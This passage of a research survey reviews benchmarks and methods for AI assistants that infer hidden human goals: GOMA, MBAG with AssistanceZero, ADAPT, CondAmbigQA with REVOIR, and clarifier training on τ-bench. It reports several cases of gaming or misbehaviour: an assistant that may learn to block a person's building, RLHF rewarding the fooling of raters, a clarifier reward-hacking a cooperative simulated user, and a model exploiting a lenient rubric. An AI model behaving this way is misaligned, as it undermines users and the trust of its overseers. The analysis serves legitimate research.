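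GOMA's main contribution is a rule for deciding when to speak. For each fact that the assistant knows, it compares the plan it expects the person to follow now with the plan they would follow if they knew the fact:

value of sharing = KL(plan with the fact ‖ plan without it) − C

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and C is the penalty for sending a message. Suppose a person looking for a plate is equally likely to try any of four cupboards. Telling them which one holds the plates makes them certain to try that cupboard, which gives a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39. Telling them the salmon's location doesn't change the plan but still incurs the penalty C. The assistant uses a similar formula for its own questions, and it stays silent if no message has a positive value.

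In 25 simulated household scenarios, pairs using GOMA took 20.08 steps on average, a speed-up of 55.8 percent over the person alone. A version that shared random facts about objects, without regard to goals, sent 5.41 messages per episode, most of them irrelevant, and did slightly better than a silent assistant. CoELA, an assistant built on a language model, sent 3.03 messages per episode and reported only on its own progress. When the person asked it for a fork, it later reported finding one, but it never told the person where to find anything else.

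Ying and colleagues then ran 60 trials with 12 people. Each person did one task alone and one with each of four assistants. GOMA again sped people up the most, and they rated it highest on all four questions. The goal-blind assistant lost its small advantage over the silent one because people stopped reading its messages.

The ratings for "the assistant understands your goal" are harder to interpret. CoELA and GOMA inferred the goal with the same method, yet people thought only GOMA understood what they wanted. GOMA's messages were about things the person needed, which made its inference visible. Such ratings therefore depend on what an assistant says as well as what it has inferred, so they can't replace a direct measure of inference.

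The 60 trials covered 20 scenarios with three trials each, so no scenario was tested under all five conditions. Some of the differences in step counts between assistants may therefore come from the tasks. The study also had no assistant that was given the true goal. GOMA and CoELA use the same goal inference, so the gap between them is evidence about communication, not about learning goals.

### Newer household results

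A good score on some later benchmarks with similar names is evidence of coordination, as in Overcooked, rather than of goal inference. In Communicative Watch-And-Help, for example, which *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses, the agents receive a common goal at the start.

Researchers still use the original hidden-goal task. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested recent language models on Online Watch-And-Help, using NOPA's planner to choose the actions. They also ran a study in which 12 people replaced the simulated person in four tasks.

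| Model inferring the goal | Speed-up, simulated person (%) | Speed-up, real people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero training | 19.1 | 19.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Goal chosen at random | −2.2 | – |

The top two do not differ significantly with real people (p = 0.24). Gemini-3-Flash produced no speed-up in the same researchers' construction grid. The grid prompts include a picture, while the household prompts describe the apartment in text and list the five kinds of task, which probably makes it easier to guess a stable and sensible goal.

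During training, a model can make any action look likely by proposing that the person wants every object in the home. To counter this, MindZero uses a language model to judge whether each proposed goal is reasonable. Without that check, the speed-up fell to 17.0 percent.

These scores are far below the 129 percent that an assistant with the true goal achieved in the NOPA experiments. But the setups differ (the newer version hides part of the apartment, for example), so the gap doesn't measure inference error. Zhang and colleagues did not report a result with the true goal, either here or in the grid.

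In other recent tests, the assistant has to infer more than the goal. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Peng, Shu and colleagues, 2024) also requires it to work out the person's physical limits, such as being unable to reach a high shelf. In *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the assistant must also decide whether to help at all. If a person wrongly believes that an apple is on the table, the robot should do nothing until they go looking for it. The best system intervened correctly 36.63 percent of the time and completed 14.36 percent of tasks. Vision-language models used directly scored below 12.05 and 3.80 percent on the same two measures.

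*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (October 2026) includes a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in a test of 60 cases where a robot must notice that someone needs guidance, a warning or interaction. GPT-6 Astra scored between 0.68 and 0.76 out of 1 for the outcome. Its timing was off by an average of about 4 seconds for warnings and 11 to 13 seconds for guidance and interaction. The robot has to recognise a need from behaviour, but the person isn't given a hidden goal from a known set, so these scores can't be compared with those from Watch-And-Help.

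## The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

NOPA's assistant had to recognise one of 661 possible goals, all of which its designers could list in advance. Nobody could list all the houses a person might want to build. Laidlaw and colleagues created the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, or MBAG, to study assistance with goals of this kind. They had three aims:

- The range of goals should be complex but structured, as human preferences are.
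- There should be several ways to help, some requiring much more knowledge of the goal than others.
- University researchers should be able to afford to train assistants in it.

### A house as the hidden goal

MBAG takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block means choosing a position and a type, so there are over 20,000 actions. About 11,000 of these appear to be ways of handing a block to the other player, which are useless in the version Laidlaw and colleagues tested because both players have unlimited blocks. Players can't reach far or break air, so only a small share of the actions is possible at any moment.

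The game gives players unlimited blocks to make helping harder. In another version of the game, players have to collect their materials, so an assistant could save the person time by fetching blocks without knowing anything about the house.

The houses come from CraftAssist, an earlier dataset for which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of them to fit a space of 9 × 8 × 8 blocks and kept separate sets for training and testing. The figure of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals must count arrangements of blocks, because the dataset contains far fewer houses. Most of those arrangements would look nothing like a house. Real houses tend to have straight walls and regular roofs, so an assistant can infer a lot about a house from a few blocks.

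The assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations. This range of tasks meets the second aim. To meet the third, the researchers wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and connects to the real game when a person wants to play.

The reward is based on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of blocks that players would have to place or break to turn the current state s into the planned house θ. If s′ is the state after both players act, the reward is

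R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The formula in the paper reverses the two distances, which would penalise correct actions, but the accompanying text makes the intended sign clear.

Without discounting, the rewards over a whole game add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. The total doesn't depend on who placed which block, and repeatedly placing and breaking the same block earns nothing. The formula doesn't directly penalise human effort, but a discount factor of 0.95 gives the assistant a reason to share the work by making early blocks worth more than late ones. A block placed 20 steps from now is worth 0.36 points, and one placed 100 steps from now is worth less than 0.01. Since a game can last 1,500 steps, an assistant trained this way has little reason to gather information that will only be useful much later.

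### Why PPO stops building

Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO, the method the ColorGrid researchers used for their followers, to train an assistant alongside a fixed human model that imitated recorded builders. With the basic version of PPO, the assistant learned to contribute nothing.

If a block has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so it first learns that building loses points, and it stops building before it learns which blocks are worth placing.

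The signal is also noisy because the shared reward depends partly on the person's actions, which the assistant can influence only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. When it worked alone and could see the plan, PPO built 96 percent of a house in five minutes on average.

The researchers tried removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The table shows the cumulative effect of these changes over 1,000 test games with unseen houses, along with results for AssistanceZero, the researchers' own method.

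| Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's place and break actions | Assistant's share of the house (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| + reward for own actions only | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| + signal for block type | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero without search in testing | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

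Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous. Each correct block the person places would then remove a chance for the assistant to earn reward, so it may learn to keep the person from building. With the shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by taking over work the person was about to do just as quickly.

The same risk applies to the scores in the table. An assistant that got in the person's way could increase its share of the building and reduce the number of human actions. Completion would drop and reveal the problem only if the assistant couldn't finish the house by itself.

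### How AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from the same noisy reward. But when they added predicting the house as an extra training task to the best version of PPO, the assistant's share fell from 7.2 to 2.8 percent.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero can calculate what each move leads to because it is given the rules and the full board position. In MBAG, both the person's next action and the reward depend on a building plan that is hidden from the assistant, so AssistanceZero has to predict them and uses those predictions to plan its own actions.

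Its network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, or *heads*:

- The *policy head* gives a probability to each action the assistant could take.
- The *value head* estimates the total future reward.
- The *goal head* gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
- The *human action head* predicts what the person will do next.

Before each move, the assistant uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search to simulate possible futures:

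1. It picks the action a that maximises Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here h is the history so far, Q is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, and π is its probability from the policy head. N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, N(h) counts all its tries from that point, and c controls how much it favours less-explored actions.
2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities and works out the new state of the grid.
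3. It estimates the reward using the goal head.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. There it uses the value head to estimate the rest of the game.
5. It updates the averages for all the actions that led to that situation.

The assistant runs 100 such simulations per move in training and 20 in testing, and favours the actions the search tried most often.

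For the third step, the assistant averages the reward over all possible houses, weighted by their probabilities:

R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | h)

It can do this without going through 10⁴⁰⁰ houses because the reward can be calculated block by block. If an empty position has a 70 percent chance of needing a stone block and a 30 percent chance of having to stay empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

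The network also updates its prediction of the house after each simulated human action. This lets the search account for what the assistant is likely to learn over the next few steps, which the Q-MDP shortcut cannot do.

After a batch of games, the policy head learns to copy the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn from the person's actual actions and the actual house. A penalty also keeps the goal head from changing its predictions too much in response to the most recent houses. In a smaller test, the assistant's share was 25 percent with this penalty and 18 percent without it, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

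AssistanceZero therefore learns to infer goals from games where the simulator supplies the correct goal only after play ends. Training this way requires a collection of fully specified goals, which are easy to produce for houses made of blocks but much harder for most of the things people want help with.

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person needed 42 fewer actions and the pair completed more of the house. Turning off the search during testing made no difference, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computing during play. Removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's share to about zero, which is good evidence that its help depends on earlier play as well as the current state of the house.

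The comparison with PPO isn't perfectly matched, because AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps and PPO for about 4.9 million, according to the published settings. More training might have helped PPO, though it would have had to close a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. The researchers also didn't test an assistant that could see the plan, so it is unclear how close 27 percent is to the best possible share.

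### Eight ways to imitate a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior before choosing a simulated person for the rest of the study. They recorded five people building houses in 18 games. The person worked alone in half of the games, and an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan in the other half.

Two of the models were trained without these recordings. They learned to build houses efficiently with PPO and AlphaZero, and represent the assumption that people are close to rational. Three used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict a person's next action. The last three used piKL, which combines a behaviour-cloning network with a tree search to favour actions that are both humanlike and useful. For both behaviour cloning and piKL, the researchers trained one model on the games people played alone, one on the games with an assistant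 and one on both.

| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, with assistant | House built after 5 min (%) | After 20 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97 | 100 |
| Cloning, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13 | 58 |
| Cloning, with assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18 | 71 |
| Cloning, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17 | 71 |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40 | 82 |
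| piKL, with assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42 | 92 |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44 | 91 |
| Real people | – | – | 42 | 95 |

The prediction error is cross-entropy, the average of −log P(a), where P(a) is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 percent. Guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would give an error of about 9.9. The PPO model did worse than that because it gave very low probabilities to many of the actions people took.

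The behaviour-cloning models were the best at predicting single actions but built too slowly. A small mistake puts the model in a situation that doesn't appear in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake. The search in piKL helps the model recover and keep building. The researchers could also choose how strongly piKL favoured useful actions over humanlike ones. With one setting it built faster but was worse at predicting people, and with another it built more slowly but predicted them slightly better. They chose a setting in between.

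Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. The model that best predicted individual actions did not produce the best assistant. For the remaining experiments, they chose the piKL model trained on both kinds of recording. It predicted people well and built at about their speed, and the assistant trained with it worked well with the other models.

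All of this depends on data from only five people. The test commands in the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, leave out one participant at a time, so the prediction errors measure how well a model predicts someone new. But four of the five had played Minecraft before, and five people can't represent all the ways someone might build.

The piKL model also plans as if the other player will do nothing. Its search produces what this report calls a literal person, and the model can teach the assistant only as much as the recorded builders did.

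### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Chatbot developers usually start with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of human-written text. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), it then learns to imitate examples of good assistance. Many developers follow this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that human raters prefer.

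Laidlaw and colleagues built MBAG versions of the first two stages. For pretraining, a behaviour-cloning model built houses in 10,000 games, and a network learned to predict that model's actions without seeing the house plans. As an assistant, this network makes the moves it predicts the person will make, much as a code-completion tool does. To produce the SFT assistant, the researchers trained the network further on recordings of the experienced player who had helped people build. They chose the training settings after testing 540 combinations.

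The pretrained and SFT assistants didn't help much when the chosen piKL model played the person. They built 2.3 and 2.9 percent of the house, respectively, and reduced the person's 245 actions by only 5 and 4. AssistanceZero built 26 percent and saved 66 actions. With each assistant, the pair completed between 90 and 93 percent of the house. These scores aren't comparable with those in the PPO table, because the piKL model builds much more of the house by itself.

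This large gap doesn't show that imitation is a poor way to train assistants in general. The SFT assistant learned from only about nine games of expert help, while AssistanceZero had millions of simulated steps and the true plan for every training house. AssistanceZero had also practised with the same human model that the researchers used in this test.

The study doesn't include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues give several reasons:

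- RLHF usually trains a single agent, while MBAG also has a person acting in the world.
- With chatbots, raters compare alternative versions of the last message. The equivalent in MBAG would be to compare single actions, but more than half of these are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.
- In language models, SFT alone can come close to the results of RLHF.

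The second reason is weaker than it looks, because raters could compare longer stretches of play. The third hardly justifies the omission, since an SFT assistant trained on so few examples could improve a lot with feedback. The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, partly because RLHF can reward an assistant for fooling its raters. The experiments don't test that claim, because they include no RLHF assistant and no situation in which an assistant would benefit from deceiving the person.

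### Sixteen people build the same house five times

Tests with real people avoid one of these problems, since none of the assistants had trained with the participants. Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 people and gave each one a different house from the test set, which the participant saw as a transparent blueprint in the game. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. Participants didn't know which kind of assistant they had. According to their project page, none of the assistants, including the human, had seen the houses before.

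People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so the researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants. They also divided each person's action count by the number of actions that person needed alone, so that large houses wouldn't count for more than small ones.

| Assistant | Mean helpfulness rating (1–5) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
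| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). Its ratings were also clearly higher than the SFT assistant's. The paper describes AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful as the expert in one place but reports a sizeable gap in another. The ratings fit the second description better. The comparison with human help also depends on one expert's skill.

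Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, such as when they broke a misplaced block. Laidlaw and colleagues call this behaviour emergent because they didn't program it directly, and say the assistant also shows an understanding of pragmatic communication. But learning from a correction doesn't require that understanding. Someone who ignored the assistant would still break a misplaced block because it isn't part of the house, so even a literal assistant could treat the action as evidence of what the plan looks like. To show pragmatic understanding, the researchers would need a case where the person does something that makes sense only as a message.

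The blueprint makes the experiment easy to score, but it also removes much of what makes helping people difficult. Someone designing a house may start with a vague idea, discover what they like as they build, or decide that the assistant's taller wall looks better, but MBAG would always count that wall as wrong. The participants were also copying a house someone else designed, so any departure from the blueprint could only be a mistake.

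Each game also has one goal, which never changes. An assistant could settle on the right plan halfway through, ignore all later evidence, and still do well. Unlike ColorGrid, MBAG therefore doesn't test whether an assistant can notice that the goal has changed. It also doesn't test whether a person and an assistant get better at working together over many tasks, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study theoretically.

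### Use since publication

The code and trained models are public, and anyone with a suitable computer can play with the assistant in Minecraft, but no research paper from 2026 appears to have used the environment. Work on closely related questions that year used other tasks, such as the four-block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac and the construction grid and simulated apartments of Zhang and colleagues. Almost all MBAG scores therefore come from the group that designed the game, and nobody seems to have published MBAG results for a recent language model.

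The company Gensyn has adapted the idea for a public demonstration. Its announcement, *Introducing BlockAssist*, describes a Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup but starts with only the game's basic commands. After each session, the program trains a new version on a recording of the player's actions, so the assistant is meant to adapt to one person over time. The announcement reports no measurements of how much the assistant helps.

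Laidlaw and colleagues hope to apply their method to language models. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. If the goal were a set of tests for a program, hiding some of them from the user would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

They also expect such an assistant to learn to ask clarifying questions, because it would be rewarded for the outcome of the whole conversation. The assistant in MBAG can't send messages, but if it is unsure how high a wall should be, it can wait for the person to build more, or it can add a block and see whether the person breaks it.

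## Assistants that can ask: ADAPT and CondAmbigQA

An assistant that can use language can ask how high a wall should be, which is more direct than adding a block to see whether the person breaks it. But a question takes up the user's time, and the answer may not change what the assistant does next. Tests of conversational assistants therefore have to measure both how much an assistant helps and whether it asks at the right times.

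### Conversation as an assistance game

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues carry the assistance game over to language by changing what its parts contain. The state consists of the outside world, such as a kitchen, and the conversation so far. Sending a message is an action, just like opening a cupboard. The user begins with a request, and the two players then take turns. The hidden goal θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The shared reward is

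R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = G(s, θ) − C(aᴴ, aᴿ)

G is the value of the final result to someone with this intent, and it counts only once, when the conversation ends. C is the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. In one experiment, a message of up to B words has no penalty, and a longer one has a penalty of (length − B)/B. With a limit of 100 words, a 150-word question has a penalty of 0.5, half the value of a perfect answer. If C were zero, an assistant would have no reason to hold back any question that might help.

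### ADAPT: breakfast with unstated preferences

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants that prepare breakfast in a simulated home for someone whose tastes they don't know. It has eight tasks, such as making toast and coffee, and 16 *personas*, simulated users with hand-written lists of preferences. A persona has about 14 preferences on average, and five or six apply to any one task. One user wants non-dairy milk, another wants the cereal poured before the milk, and a third wants espresso if the kitchen has a machine and pour-over coffee if it doesn't. Most objects have a 70 percent chance of being in the home, so the assistant can't rely on a fixed plan.

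A language model with the persona's full list of preferences plays the user. It answers questions about those preferences, but if the assistant asks where something is, it tells the assistant to go and look. Afterwards, hand-written programs check each preference that applies, and the score is the share satisfied. If the assistant never makes the coffee, every preference about coffee counts as violated, so the score depends on skill at the task as well as on learning what the user wants.

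| Assistant | Questions per task | Preferences satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5 |
| ReAct (writes a short thought before each action) | 2.3 | 36.1 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained to ask) | 9.8 | 44.1 |
| Asks before every action | 22.2 | 52.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5 |

All five assistants use the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The first is goal-blind, since it learns only the name of the task from the user, and the last is fully informed. The fully informed assistant still misses a third of the preferences because it makes mistakes such as fetching the butter and toasting the bread but not putting the butter on the toast. With this model, then, learning the preferences adds about 38 points.

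The assistant that asks before every action gets about two thirds of the way to a full score on ADAPT. It wastes many of its questions on things it could check for itself, such as whether the stove is on medium heat. ADAPT doesn't penalize it for the 22 questions the user has to answer.

Reflection-DPO, Patel and colleagues' training method, starts from a "teacher" that knows the preferences. Where the teacher and the untrained assistant would act differently, the assistant suggests a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. The question becomes a training example if it makes that action sufficiently more probable. When Patel and colleagues left this step out and trained only on the teacher's actions, the score fell to 17.5 percent, well below the score of the assistant that never asks. The teacher already knows the preferences and has no need to ask, so an assistant that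 copies it learns to act on information it doesn't have.

### CondAmbigQA: one question, several meanings

*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 questions whose correct answer depends on what the user means. One of them is when the United States left the gold standard. The answer is 1933 if the user means the end of convertibility at home, 1968 if they mean the end of the legal requirement to hold gold reserves, and 1971 if they mean the end of convertibility abroad. Li and colleagues call each meaning a *condition*. GPT-4o drafted the conditions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and human annotators reviewed them. The first drafts were satisfactory for 40 percent of the questions, and two more rounds of feedback raised this to 85 percent.

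In the original CondAmbigQA test, a model reads the passages and lists every condition with its answer, without interacting with a user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned this into an assistance game by having GPT-4o-mini play a user whose hidden intent is one of the conditions. The assistant doesn't get the passages. A second language model compares the assistant's final answer with the reference answer for that condition and gives a score between 0 and 1.

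The usable part of this scale is narrow. Repeating the reference answer word for word scores 0.995, but when Llama 3.1 8B is given that answer and rewords it, it scores only 0.62. The same model scores 0.49 when it answers without asking anything. Learning what the user meant therefore raises this assistant's score by roughly 0.13 points, and the methods being compared often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

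### What a question is worth

A common way to choose questions is by *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the goal:

EIG(q) = H(b) − E[H(b′)], where H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

Here b is the assistant's current belief, b′ is its belief after the answer to question q, and E averages over the answers the user might give. The *value of information* is instead the amount by which the answer should improve the result:

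VoI(q) = E[maxₐ Ḡ(a; b′)] − maxₐ Ḡ(a; b)

Ḡ(a; b) is the expected reward of action a under belief b. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the name for the first term alone and compare it with the second, which leads to the same decisions.)

Suppose a user asks for tea. Their favourite is equally likely to be any of four kinds, but the kitchen has only green tea. There is a 25 percent chance that they take sugar. The assistant scores 1 if it gets the sugar right and 0 if it doesn't, minus 0.1 for each question it asks.

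| | "Which tea is your favourite?" | "Do you take sugar?" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Expected reward without asking | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected reward after the answer | 0.75 | 1 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0.25 |
| Value after the cost of asking | −0.10 | 0.15 |

An assistant that maximises information gain asks about the favourite tea, because the answer removes more than twice as much uncertainty as an answer about sugar would, but it then makes green tea whatever the answer is. An assistant that maximises the value of information asks about the sugar instead, because that answer can change what it does.

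Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the two measures agree if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true intent. This reward would suit a quiz about what the user wants, but in most tasks some details of the intent matter a lot and others don't matter at all.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also restate the classic result that the value of information is never negative for an assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the best action from the same set before and after the answer. Such an assistant can always take the action it would have taken without asking, so its only reason not to ask is the burden on the user.

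### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

The method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built on this idea is called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It needs no training. For an ambiguous question, it uses a language model in four steps:

1. It proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, are its belief.
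2. It writes five possible clarifying questions.
3. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the belief and estimates how good its final answer would then be.
4. It subtracts the costs of the messages and asks the best question only if that beats answering now.

After a real reply, the assistant repeats the steps. Each time, it assumes it will act right after the next answer, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with a second one.

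In ADAPT, REVOIR asks all its questions first and then carries out a complete plan, while Patel and colleagues' assistants could ask at any point. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried representing the belief either as several complete sets of preferences or as a separate probability for each preference. They also tried putting the full preference lists of 12 personas in the prompt as examples. "Known" personas are among those 12 and "new" ones are not.

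| REVOIR's belief | Examples in the prompt | Known personas (%) | New personas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sets | No | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| Separate preferences | No | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| Complete sets | Yes | 49.5 | 50.2 |
| Separate preferences | Yes | 58.8 | 56.0 |

Every version asked between 2.0 and 2.4 questions per task. The best one scored 13 to 15 points higher than Reflection-DPO while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also scored 5 to 7 points higher than the assistant that asks before every action, with about a tenth as many questions.

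The comparison has some weaknesses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues copied the other assistants' scores from the earlier paper, in which the untrained assistants saw no example personas. Also, when REVOIR is tested on a known persona, its prompt already contains the user's whole list of preferences, although nothing marks it as this user's. Having the list seems to have mattered little. In the two versions without examples, the distinction between known and new personas is meaningless, yet the scores still differ by 2 points, so the 2.8-point gap in the last row could easily be chance. Without examples, REVOIR's best version still scores 49.5 percent with new personas, against 42.9 for Reflection-DPO.

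It is harder to tell how much REVOIR learns from its questions. Adding the examples raised the first version's score by about 15 points without many more questions, probably because it learned from them what people tend to want at breakfast. A goal-blind assistant could also use this knowledge of the prior. The full results include no assistant that has the same examples and planner but can't ask, so they don't show how much of the score comes from good guesses and how much from good questions. The question count is also a rough measure of effort, because "Do you want milk?" and "How do you like your breakfast?" each count as one question.

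### More reasoning, fewer questions

On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR's main advantage was that it asked fewer questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, two other assistants came close to its score but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. One, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call REIGN, is identical to REVOIR except that it maximises information gain. The other asks until its uncertainty falls below a threshold. With Llama 3.1 8B, REIGN asked up to nine questions and still scored slightly below REVOIR. It kept asking as long as the answers made the user's intent clearer, even when they no longer improved the final answer.

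Nguyen-Hien and colleagues then tested whether longer reasoning would be enough for a language model to make good decisions about asking questions. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they first understood it. All the models tested are small and inexpensive, so larger ones might behave differently.

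Results from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite exposed a problem with the scoring. When the model answered directly with some reasoning, it did better than every method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions. The rubric doesn't deduct points for length or for covering meanings the user didn't have in mind, as long as the answer includes the intended one. Listing every meaning was appropriate in the original test by Li and colleagues, but in the assistance-game version it lets an assistant score well without learning anything about the user.

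### When the user can correct the answer

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran CondAmbigQA in two versions. In one, the assistant's first answer is final. In the other, the user can either accept the answer or say in one sentence what they meant, in which case the assistant tries again.

The second ending makes asking less attractive. Suppose that a request has two meanings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, that the right answer is worth 1, and that a question and a correction each cost the user 0.1. If the first answer is final, guessing is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong answer, guessing is worth

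0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

Asking has gone from 0.2 points better to 0.07 points worse. The user has to answer every question but has to correct the assistant only when it guesses wrong. A benchmark that allows no corrections therefore overstates the value of asking, at least for tasks where a real user could correct a mistake. In ADAPT, for example, the simulated user can't object when the assistant reaches for the wrong milk, though most people would.

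A wrong first attempt can do lasting damage, such as when an assistant deletes the wrong files. In the example, asking first is better again once the combined penalty for a wrong attempt and its correction exceeds 0.33. A benchmark designer who allows corrections therefore has to decide how heavily to penalize mistakes.

The table shows how assistants using Llama 3.1 8B responded to the change. The word limits are for the assistant's messages.

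| Assistant | Questions, first answer final | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, 100-word limit | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| REVOIR, 400-word limit | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 |
| REIGN, 100-word limit | 1.96 | 2.24 | 1.39 |
| REIGN, 400-word limit | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions in the version where the user would correct it. ReAct asked more, even though it was told that the user would correct it and that it could answer sooner. All of these assistants scored between 0.53 and 0.57 in both versions, so a benchmark that reported only answer quality would hardly distinguish them.

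Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that REVOIR also needs fewer clarifications overall, counting questions and corrections together. This is true at the larger word limits but not at the smallest, where the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. Another assistant, Claude Haiku 4.5, also adjusted to the possibility of corrections. It already asked few questions and almost stopped asking when the user could correct it, except when REIGN chose its questions.

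### Simulated users that give too much away

The value of a question also depends on who answers it, and an assistant trained with a simulated user can learn to exploit how that user answers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in their preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They used τ-bench, in which a language model agent handles requests to a shop or an airline by calling software tools, while another model plays the customer. The customer starts with a vague request. They added a small third model, the clarifier, which looks at the result of each tool call and decides whether to ask the customer something.

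They trained the clarifier with a reward based on information gain. For a conversation x, a question Q and an answer A, it is

reward = (1/L) · [log P(θ | x, Q, A) − log P(θ | x)]

Here θ is a written description of the customer's goal, L is its length in tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes), and P is the probability that the clarifier itself assigns to θ. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal easier to predict, and zero if the clarifier doesn't ask.

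In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking whether they still want the exchange earns −0.05, because the answer repeats what the agent already knows. Asking how they want to pay earns 0.65, because the answer includes the gift card number, which makes each token of the goal description about 1.9 times as probable on average.

In early training runs, the clarifier soon earned a high reward by repeatedly asking whether the customer had anything to add, but it had not learned to work out what information was missing. The repeated questions worked because the standard simulated customer is cooperative and has instructions to reveal its goal little by little, so it treated each one as a cue to reveal the next part. A real customer would probably answer "no", since people often don't know what an agent needs.

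Deng and colleagues therefore trained the clarifier with a stricter simulator, which answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all" and gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. They tested the clarifier with the standard, cooperative simulator, where vague questions could still have worked, so the test scores can't confirm that the stricter training was necessary. They report that vague questions failed in more complex cases, but give no scores for this.

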